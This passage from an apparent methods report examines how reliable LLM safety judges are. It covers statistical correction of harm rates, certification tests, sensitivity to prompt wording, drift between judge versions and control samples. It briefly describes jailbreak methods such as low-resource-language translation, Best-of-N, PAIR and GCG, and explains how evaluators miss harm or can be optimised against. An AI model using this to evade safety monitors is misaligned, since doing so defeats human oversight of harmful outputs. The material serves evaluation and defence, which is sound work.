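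When harm is rare, the calibration set therefore needs many harmless samples. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would give about 11 harmless samples for every harmful one here. A team that wants to prove a high true positive rate also needs many harmful samples, so one set of labels may not serve both purposes efficiently.

When the error rates are right, the correction works well. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracy rates, each with 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration samples. The 95% intervals from the correction contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The intervals from raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled.

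### When the corrected rate is impossible

Several recent papers show what goes wrong when the error rates are poorly known or come from the wrong data.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one error rate was estimated from just three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

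In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the corrected values were too high instead, with 30 of 35 exceeding 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so sampling error was not the main cause. The paper had estimated each judge's error rates on a full test set and then used them to correct scores on easier subsets, where the judge made fewer mistakes. A safety team could make the same mistake by measuring the false positive rate on harmless prompts designed to look alarming and then applying it to ordinary traffic. The correction would subtract too many false positives and make the model look safer than it is.

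If an evaluator flags nothing, p is zero, and the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. This happened in *Catching One in Five*, where the judge flagged none of the batch of 23 confirmed defects. *Catching One in Five* concludes that, without human data, a rate of 0% from the judge puts no limit on the true rate.

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it also becomes unstable when an evaluator is little better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes reporting this difference before relying on a corrected rate. The difference is 0.85 for the invented evaluator. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade one model's answers to biology questions, it was 0.09, with an interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the flag rate about 11 times larger. For another model's answers, the difference was 0.38,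 so error rates may not carry over from one graded model to the next.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report the correction. It used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers redrew both the papers and those two error rates at random 10,000 times and recalculated the corrected rate each time. The calibration set contained no pairs of human comments, and the researchers say they had not tested the important assumption that the judge's error rates would be the same for those pairs.

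### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network offers as an option, doesn't need separate estimates of the two error rates. With a random sample of outputs that people have labelled, its simplest form is:

corrected rate = flag rate on all outputs − (flag rate on the sample − true harm rate on the sample)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also analyse a tuned version, which starts from the human labels and adds only part of the evaluator's information:

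corrected rate = true harm rate on the sample + λ × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 leaves out the evaluator's verdicts. The best value lies in between and depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels.

The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the invented evaluator. It assumes 200 randomly chosen outputs with human labels and a very large number with evaluator verdicts only:

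| Method | Standard error at a 10% harm rate | Standard error at a 1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 0.70 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.4 points | 0.66 points |

At a harm rate of 10%, the evaluator improves the estimate whichever method the team uses. At 1%, the Rogan–Gladen correction and the simple form of prediction-powered inference are both much worse than using the 200 human labels alone. The tuned version sets λ to about 0.15, which gives the evaluator little weight, and gains very little from it. A real team would do slightly worse than the table suggests, because it would have to estimate λ from a sample with only about two harmful outputs.

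Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the Rogan–Gladen correction works better than using the same labels to measure the harm rate directly. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs helps only if the harm rate is between about 6% and 94%. Even one that is right 99% of the time helps only if the rate is above about 1%. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

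The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the labels come from a different population than the traffic being measured. Suppose a team labelled a batch with a 10% harm rate, where the evaluator overstated harm by 3.5 percentage points, and now wants to measure traffic with a harm rate of 1%. The evaluator flags 5.85% of the new traffic. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 3.5 points and give 2.35%, more than twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 1%, provided that the evaluator's true and false positive rates hadn't changed.

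That condition may not hold, because traffic with less harm will often differ in topic and style as well, and the earlier evidence on specificity suggests that the error rates would then change too. Drawing a fresh random sample of the outputs in question is safer than assuming that the old error rates still apply. With such a sample, simple prediction-powered inference is unbiased whatever the evaluator's error rates are.

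### Certifying that a failure rate is low

A release decision often needs a yes or no more than an estimate: is the failure rate below some tolerance? Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the Rogan–Gladen relationship into a test for this. It starts from the presumption that the model is unsafe, and certifies the model only if the evidence against that is strong enough. The steps are:

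1. Set the tolerance, α, and the acceptable risk of certifying a model that exceeds it, such as 5%.
2. Run the evaluator on a small human-labelled set and estimate its true and false positive rates.
3. Calculate the flag rate that a model exactly at the tolerance would produce: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
4. Lower that figure by a safety margin to get the threshold. For a 5% risk, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, which include the uncertainty in both error rates.
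5. Run the evaluator on a large unlabelled set and certify the model if its flag rate is below the threshold.

Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and the team has the same 10,000 graded outputs and 300 calibration samples as before. A model exactly at the tolerance would have a flag rate of 9.25%. Subtracting the margin of about 2.5 points gives a threshold of 6.8%. A model that really fails 1% of the time has a flag rate of 5.85% and passes.

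With a tolerance of 2%, the threshold drops to 4.2%. A flawless model would usually fail this test, because the evaluator flags 5% of harmless outputs. With these samples, a flawless model has at least an even chance of passing only if the tolerance is about 3% or higher.

The chemist's formula does apply here. The flag rate rises linearly with the harm rate, starting at the false positive rate when there is no harm, with a slope of TPR − FPR. ICH lets laboratories use the uncertainty in a calibration line's intercept as σ. With 200 harmless samples, that uncertainty is about 1.54 percentage points, so the detection limit for the population is 3.3 × 1.54 / 0.85, or about 6%. A harm rate much lower than that is hard to tell apart from zero, and a flawless model would pass a 6% tolerance nearly every time.

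People could do better with the same number of labels. If they checked 300 random outputs and found no failures, the team could certify a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Feng and colleagues give a condition under which their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a safe model. With a true failure rate of 1%, a tolerance of 2% and a true positive rate of 90%, the evaluator's false positive rate must be below about 0.45%, and the invented evaluator's is 11 times that.

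Certifying a very low failure rate also requires many outputs. Even with a perfect evaluator, a team would need about 3,000 outputs without a failure to certify a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 for a rate below 0.01%.

### How strong is the guarantee?

The theorem in *Noisy but Valid* limits the risk of wrongly certifying a model to the chosen level, such as 5%, plus a remainder that shrinks as all three samples grow (the graded outputs and the harmful and harmless calibration samples). The theorem doesn't give the size of this remainder, so it is weaker than the finite-sample control claimed in the abstract. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when the calibration set is extremely small or failures are rare, and suggest exact methods for those cases. Rare failures are often the main case for a safety team. At a base rate of 1%, a random calibration set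 of 200 outputs would contain about two harmful ones, far too few to estimate a true positive rate.

The test also rests on several assumptions:

- The human labels are correct. The paper says that tasks where people disagree about safety remain an open problem.
- The evaluator has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the large set.
- The team chose the evaluator using other data. Trying five evaluators on the calibration set and keeping the best would raise the risk of a wrong certificate.

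Reusing a calibration set adds a further risk. The 5% allows for the chance of drawing an unlucky set, but a team that tests ten models with the same unlucky set could wrongly certify several of them.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, which used small or older models, the test kept wrong certifications to about the intended 5%. The main simulation set the tolerance at 25%, far higher than most developers would accept for serious harm, so it provides little evidence about how the test performs at tolerances of 1% or less.

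Prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the models that should have been certified, especially when the judge was poor. Feng and colleagues accept this but argue that their test is easier to interpret, because it shows whether a failure to certify comes from too many false positives, too few labels or the model itself. The test is therefore useful for choosing an evaluator and planning a study. For the final decision, tuned prediction-powered inference or human labels alone seem better, at least when failures are rare.

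### Having people check the flags

The evaluator can still save a lot of work on rare failures if people check what it flags. In the example with a 1% base rate, it flags 585 of 10,000 outputs. People who read all 585 would find the 90 harmful ones. Dividing 90 by the true positive rate of 0.90 gives an estimated total of 100 harmful outputs, or 1%. False positives no longer affect the estimate, because people have removed them. If the team estimated the true positive rate from 100 harmful samples, the standard error is about 0.11 percentage points. Labelling 585 randomly chosen outputs instead would give a standard error of 0.41 percentage points.

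This makes the true positive rate much more important. If the evaluator catches only 45% of the harm in this population, those 90 harmful outputs imply a failure rate of 2%. Reviewing the flagged outputs would not reveal the mistake, so the team would have to look for missed harm among the 9,415 outputs that passed. Only 10 of those are harmful if the true positive rate is 90%, but 110 are if it is 45%, in which case a random sample of 300 would contain three or four on average. Finding none would be fairly good evidence against a rate as low as 45%, but it could not distinguish 90% from 80%.

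## Do repeated gradings and reworded instructions give the same answer?

An evaluator that had a true positive rate of 90% when the team tested it might give different verdicts on the same outputs the next day, or after someone makes a small wording change to its prompt. Laboratories test precision (how closely repeated results agree) separately from accuracy because a method can be consistent and still be wrong, like the judges that favoured whichever answer came first.

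### How laboratories measure precision and robustness

ICH's Q2(R2) guideline covers three properties that a single laboratory can test:

- **Repeatability** is agreement between results under the same conditions over a short time. The laboratory needs at least nine measurements across the procedure's range, such as three at each of three concentrations, or at least six at 100% of the test concentration.
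- **Intermediate precision** is agreement when days, analysts or equipment change. ICH sets no minimum here, and the laboratory chooses the variations that matter for its routine work.
- **Robustness** is stability when the laboratory deliberately changes the method's own settings.

The laboratory reports a confidence interval for the standard deviation, as it does for accuracy. Six measurements is a low minimum, because with only six the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed one.

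ICH doesn't expect laboratories to study each source of variation separately, and encourages designed experiments, which vary several settings at once according to a plan. Suppose a chemist wants to compare two temperatures, two flow rates and two instruments. Running all eight combinations lets the chemist estimate each setting's effect by comparing four runs with the other four. Changing one setting at a time takes only four runs, but it estimates each effect from just two of them and can't show whether the flow rate matters more on one instrument than on the other.

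### What to vary for an evaluator

| Laboratory test | What the team varies for an evaluator | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing: it grades the same outputs again within hours | Share of verdicts that change |
| Intermediate precision | Day, server, account | Changed verdicts and change in the harm rate |
| Robustness | Prompt wording, temperature, threshold, rule for unreadable verdicts | The same, for each setting |
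| Revalidation | Version of the judge model | Error rates against reference labels |

Temperature here is the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word.

Grading one output six times gives a safety team very little information if the verdict is yes/no, although six repeats of one sample are useful in chemistry. If all six verdicts agree, the chance of a different verdict next time could still be as high as 39%. Grading a few hundred outputs three times each is more informative. These outputs should include borderline cases in roughly their natural proportion, because most changes in verdict will probably come from them.

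### Repeating the same grading

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make their output repeatable. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five models judge whether transcripts of AI agents broke a written safety policy, and ran each grading three times at temperature zero. Between any two runs, the verdict changed on 0.7% of transcripts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini.

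This kind of noise affects individual verdicts more than totals. A team would see a disagreement rate of 6.8% if the evaluator's verdicts were coin tosses on 13.6% of outputs and always the same on the rest. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, those 136 coin tosses would give the harm rate a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in AI answers to medical questions and had GPT-4.1 score each original answer and its altered copy against a list of criteria. They repeated the grading on another day. The original scored higher in 30.1% of the 1,921 pairs on the first day and 31.2% on the second, but the outcome (whether the original scored higher, lower or the same) changed for 13% of individual pairs.

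That 13% overstates how often a single verdict changed. Each question had about 11 criteria, so each outcome combined about 23 verdicts, and one change could be enough to break a tie. If every change had altered an outcome, a change rate of about 0.6% per verdict would have produced the 13%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some changes would not have affected the outcome. The criteria were medical, so a harmfulness grader could be more or less consistent.

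A single run may therefore be good enough for a benchmark score, but it is riskier when someone will act on an individual verdict, for example by blocking a customer's conversation. Taking the majority of three runs helps with outputs that the evaluator usually gets right, as it does with human labellers. It does not help with outputs on which the evaluator is equally likely to give either verdict, so a person should judge those.

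Raising the temperature seems to add noise without making a judge much stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the judge, the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores. But for the 11 judges also run at temperature zero, the average score changed by no more than 9 points.

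### Rewording the instructions

Prompt wording can shift the total, and more runs with the same prompt don't average that shift away. Zhang (2026) measured this in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, using 12 judge prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half of the prompts told the judge to check an answer claim by claim, and half to assess it as a whole. Half also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

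Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts to grade six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, which made 28,812 judgments. The table shows the percentage of DeepSeek V3's answers that it called harmful:

| Prompt type | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Whole answer, expert persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
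| Whole answer, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The answers were identical each time, but the 12 harmful rates ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, with a standard deviation of about 8.8 points. The sampling error from using 400 requests is only about 2.2 points (the square root of 0.262 × 0.738 / 400). Quadrupling the number of requests would halve the sampling error but not change the effect of wording. An ordinary confidence interval for a harm rate covers only the sampling error, so it would make this result look much more certain than it is.

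Small edits to the instructions were enough to change the rate. In the second row, the rate was 21.1% with the first wording, whose general instructions read "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition". It was 35.1% with the third, whose general instructions read "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

The third wording gave the highest rate in every row and accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the table, but it isn't clear why it was so much stricter. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter, but two of the four prompts concerned have no persona. The paper reproduces the general instructions but not the messages containing each request and answer, so a difference in those messages could also be the cause.

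The table also shows why it helps to vary several settings at once. Assessing the whole answer instead of separate claims raised the rate by about 12 points with the first wording but by only 3 with the third. A team that tested this change with a single wording could have found either a large effect or a small one, depending on the wording it used.

The gap between the highest and lowest rates was largest for DeepSeek V3, followed by 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (which was also the judge), 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1. The models' rankings were mostly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between prompts, and DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12. The least stable pair was GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose order flipped between prompts in 84% of resampled datasets. But in the actual data, GLM-5 looked safer under only two of the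 12 prompts, by less than 2 points.

Sensitivity also varied by type of harm:

| Category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Highest minus lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
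| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so on these figures it accounts for most of the swing in the overall rate. People disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a copyrighted text counts as harmful. The results for weapons and hacking are much less alarming, although 4.3 points is still a lot when the average rate is 5.5%. The category figures should be treated with caution, because they imply an average harmful rate of about 9.4% across the whole benchmark, but the rates for the six models average 12.2%.

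Zhang had no human labels, so nobody can say whether 13% or 38% is closer to DeepSeek V3's true harm rate. Fixing one prompt would make the rate repeatable but still arbitrary. A team should compare several wordings against reference labels, then validate the best one on other labelled outputs. Correcting the harm rate with a random human-labelled sample also helps, because the corrected rates from all 12 prompts should then agree to within sampling error.

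### Rewording the policy

An evaluator should change its verdicts when a policy's meaning changes and keep them when only the wording does. A protocol needs to test both, because an evaluator that ignored the policy altogether would pass the rewording test.

Weng and colleagues used transcripts from two public benchmarks to test two kinds of change to a safety policy. They reworded a policy by changing sentence structure, swapping in synonyms, or moving its exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning in six respects, including scope and exceptions. Separately, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

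Some verdicts would have changed anyway, so they subtracted the disagreement between identical runs from the share that changed after rewording:

| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Extra changes, all rewording | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
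| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Most of GPT-5.4 mini's changes were noise, so without the subtraction it would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model of the five, showed no extra changes from rewording. This suggests that sensitivity to wording may shrink as judges improve, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

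The judges distinguished real changes from cosmetic ones, though not as cleanly as a safety team would want. Making the policy lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. Rewording changed at most an extra 9.1% of verdicts, except for Gemini 3 Flash, where altering the sentence structure changed an extra 10.4%. The paper's table therefore doesn't support its claim that judges react to both kinds of change "with comparable strength".

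Human labels differed between strict and lenient standards on half of the transcripts used from the larger benchmark, compared with about a tenth of that benchmark overall. This could have inflated the effect of rewording, but on the clear cases alone, the four smaller judges still showed extra changes of 2.7% to 6.5%.

Weng and colleagues also propose a Judge Card, a short standard report on an evaluator. It lists the results of these tests along with the model version, the date, the number of repeated runs, the output format and the rule for reading verdicts. These are good things to report, and publishing most of them takes no extra work. They found that the ranking of judges changed under a second policy, so each policy needs its own card.

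The single score at the top of the card is less useful than the separate results. It depends mainly on what share of an evaluator's changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent wording, and hardly at all on how many verdicts changed. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 0.54 out of 1, which the card labels "Fragile", although rewording changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. GPT-5.4 mini gets 0.70, even though it was slightly noisier and slightly more sensitive to rewording.

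### Verdicts that nobody can read

Prompted graders sometimes return output that the software can't parse, such as a verdict in the wrong format or a refusal to grade. Teams often drop these cases, which means assuming that they resemble the rest. They may not, since a grader seems more likely to refuse to grade very harmful text.

In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of judgments were unreadable. If 0.5% of an evaluator's readable judgments were "harmful", counting the unreadable ones as harmful too would raise the rate to about 5%. Zhang reports that the main conclusions hold either way, but the figures in that check don't match the main results. They look more like those from a supplementary run that split the prompts among three judges.

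In Weng and colleagues' study, the treatment of unreadable verdicts made a large difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate of extra verdict changes from rewording was 7.6% among readable verdicts and 26.6% if every unreadable one counted as a change. A protocol should set the rule for counting unreadable verdicts in advance, limit their share, and require the harm rate to be reported twice, once with all of them counted as harmful and once with none.

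### Separating strictness, bias and noise

When an evaluator disagrees with people, the remedy depends on the kind of disagreement. The UK AI Security Institute has published a regression framework for telling the kinds apart, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out in detail. A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. For yes/no verdicts, a version of theirs would be:

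log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader + model + (grader × model) + (grader × item)

Log-odds means ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a flag. The terms work as follows:

- The grader term is strictness, or how readily a grader flags outputs in general.
- The model term is how often a model's outputs draw flags, whoever grades them. This is usually what the team wants to know.
- The combined terms are biases. They show whether a grader is unusually hard or easy on one model, or on one test item.
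- Noise is the variation that remains when the same grader sees the same output again.

Suppose people flag 10% of model A's outputs and 20% of model B's. A grader that is stricter than people by 0.5 on the log-odds scale would flag about 15% and 29%, and the models would keep their order. If the grader flagged 15% and 20% instead, it would be too strict with model A only, and moving the threshold wouldn't fix that.

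The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term. According to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, this is useful when data are noisy or limited. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, graders agreed less often than they would have by chance. Agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, so the graders had mostly been applying different standards rather than answering at random. An ordinary agreement score couldn't have shown this. But all of their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without showing how real graders behave.

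Sunkavalli's essay study gives an idea of what real proportions can look like. Its 12 judges scored 977 essays three times each, and a related analysis split the variance:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of each judge | 4,048 | 42% |
| Judges' particular reactions to essays or essay topics | 3,716 | 39% |
| Noise between repeated runs | 1,877 | 19% |

Averaging three runs reduces only the noise, so it would cut the combined standard deviation of these three components from about 98 points to about 92 on the 1,000-point scale. Adjusting each judge's strictness against human scores would bring larger gains here. The proportions for harm could be quite different. To find them, a team has to grade at least some outputs more than once, or it can't separate noise from a grader's particular reaction to an output.

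### When the judge model changes

A new version of the judge model is in effect a new instrument. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score shifted by more than chance would explain in all five:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
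| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the score change was unpredictable even within one model family. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' marks fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. An AI developer could similarly conclude that a model was less safe when the judge was only stricter. Scoring each version against 100 human-marked essays removed nearly all of this false decline on average, but the judges still disagreed over particular essays.

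Under ICH's guideline, a change to a validated procedure may require partial or full revalidation, depending on which performance characteristics it affects. For an evaluator, a reasonable division would be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the judge model | All tests |
| New wording, same policy | Error rates, near misses and repeatability |
| New meaning in the policy | All tests, with new labels where verdicts should differ |
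| New threshold | Error rates and detection limit, recalculated from stored scores |
| New rule for unreadable verdicts | Error rates, recalculated from stored responses |
| New server or account | Control samples, then more if they fail |

Most of this takes little work if the team has kept its labelled outputs. Because the text is the same, the labels remain valid unless the policy's meaning has changed, and the main task is running the new evaluator. Before switching, the team should run the old and new versions on the same outputs, since the old one may not stay available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider restricted it as a legacy model.

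### Control samples before each session

Providers can also change a model without changing its name, so a rule that requires revalidation after every update may never take effect. Laboratories face a similar problem with instruments that drift, and they address it with system suitability tests, which are regular checks built into the procedure. European Pharmaceutical Review's *ICH Q14* gives the example of a minimum separation between two related substances. *Robustness tests* (2021) quotes ICH's recommendation that laboratories use their robustness results to set up these checks.

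For an evaluator, the equivalent is a fixed set of outputs that it grades before each session. Obvious cases are poor controls because their verdicts hardly ever change. Outputs whose verdicts changed when the team reworded the prompt or tried another model version are better, but the set should also include a few obvious cases to catch a complete failure.

The pass mark has to allow for ordinary noise. Suppose a team regrades 50 control outputs, and each verdict has a 1% chance of differing from the stored one when nothing is wrong. If the team stops work whenever three or more differ, about 1.4% of sessions will produce a false alarm. The same rule would have an 89% chance of catching an update that changed 10% of verdicts. But if each verdict had a 6.8% chance of differing when nothing was wrong, the rule would stop work in two-thirds of normal sessions. The team therefore needs to measure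 repeatability on the control outputs themselves before it sets the pass mark.

Smaller shifts take more controls to detect. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100. A yes/no verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so a safety team would probably need more controls to detect a comparable shift.

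When the controls fail, the team should set aside that session's verdicts and look for the cause. It should also regrade a sample of outputs from earlier sessions, going back to the last one where the controls passed. Passing controls show that the evaluator still grades the control outputs as it did before, but not how well it grades outputs unlike them.

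## Does a validation hold for new models, and for systems optimised against the evaluator?

Control samples stay the same from one session to the next, but the outputs an evaluator has to grade change. Developers release new models, people find new ways to attack them, and a developer may train a model on the evaluator's verdicts. Any of these can produce text unlike anything in the validation study.

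Laboratories handle the ordinary form of this problem by validating a method for named kinds of sample. A test that finds salmonella in lettuce may miss it in chocolate because substances in the chocolate can interfere, so a laboratory has to check the test on chocolate first. Eiras and colleagues call for the equivalent for safety judges, "clearer applicability domains".

### The range of valid use

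A validation report for an evaluator could state its range like this (the entries are invented):

| | Inside the range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Models graded | Four named models | Any other model, including their successors |
| Attacks | None, or persuasion with up to 10 attempts per request | Automated search over thousands of attempts |
| Languages | English and French | Zulu |
| Format | Single replies of up to 2,000 words | Transcripts of AI agents using tools |
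| Date | Outputs from before July 2026 | Later slang and events |
| Training | Nobody trained or selected the models on the evaluator's verdicts | Somebody did |

The evaluator may still work outside this range, but nobody has shown that it does.

An evaluator's results on a few models are weak evidence of how it will perform on the next one. Suppose its true positive rate is 92%, 90%, 88% and 74% on four models, an average of 86%. If a fifth model is a random draw from the same population, the 95% prediction interval for the evaluator's rate on it runs from about 57% to 100%. The report should also give each model's figure separately, because the average alone doesn't show the 74%.

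**Languages.** Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and translated the answers back. Its success rate depended almost entirely on the evaluator:

- 96.0% with a keyword filter, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success
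- 62.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences
- 2.7% with Qwen3-30B following written grading instructions

The attack ranked first of the eight under the filter and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. The study had no reference labels, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator was wrong. But the researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping anyone.

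Evaluators need separate validation on agent transcripts because the harm may lie in an action, such as deleting a customer's files, that the agent's messages describe blandly. Good results on chat replies are weak evidence that an evaluator can interpret a log of commands.

**Date.** Alloula and colleagues report that judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached F1 scores of at most 67% on the English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024 when they got no explanation of the terms. With explanations, some smaller models performed about as well as those two. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. A team can therefore extend the date range with little effort by adding a glossary to the prompt, then checking the result on new labelled examples.

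Testing every combination is impractical. Four models, five attacks, three languages and two formats make 120 combinations, and 100 harmful examples of each would require 12,000 labels. A team can test the combinations that occur in its own use and exclude the rest from the stated range.

### A human audit of four judges

The largest test of whether judges cope with new models and attacks is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and used five attacks on four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters:

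- direct prompting, which sends the unchanged request repeatedly
- Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, each with small random changes to the characters
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
- GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request
- GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide the search

People rated 6,642 of the resulting outputs from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-example quiz rated the other 4,272. The ratings measured willingness, so a confident recipe that couldn't work still counted as harmful.

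Schwinn and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of the judges Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of the 27B Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for labelling an output harmful would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

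Agreement among the judges did not indicate whether they were right. On several requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. One judge had an overall accuracy of 54%, but it was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, its accuracy in those cases would have been about 54% too. A majority vote among judges like these mostly repeats their shared mistakes.

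Label errors can't explain such low accuracy. The researchers reviewed 90 labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. If 5% of all labels were wrong, evenly in both directions, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced set.

### The effect of labelling only flagged outputs

The way the researchers chose the outputs is a bigger problem. Before anyone labelled anything, they ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and kept only the outputs that it flagged. Their reason was practical: nearly all the others would have been refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling those would have used up the budget. People found 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts make 78% harmless.)

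This selection can make other judges look much worse than they are. Suppose judges A and B are both as good as the invented evaluator, so that each catches 90 of 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 45 of 900 harmless ones. Similar texts confuse them, and B also flags 30 of the 45 harmless outputs that A flags. People then label only A's 135 flags:

| Judge B's results | All 1,000 outputs | Only the 135 that A flagged |
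|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90 of 100 (90%) | 83 of 90 (92%) |
| Harmless outputs passed | 855 of 900 (95%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 92.5% | 63% |

B is the same judge in both columns, but the second column leaves out the 855 harmless outputs that A passed, and B was right about nearly all of them. Judge A would score exactly 50% on a balanced set of its own flags, however good it was, because it flagged every item. Any judge that closely resembles StrongREJECT should therefore score near 50% in this study. The threshold-free comparison has the same weakness, since it also leaves out the easy harmless outputs.

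Diagnostic researchers call this flaw partial verification bias. It usually arises because the result of the test under study determines who gets the reference test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men above a certain PSA level, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Checking only the positives makes a test's true positive rate look too high and its true negative rate too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

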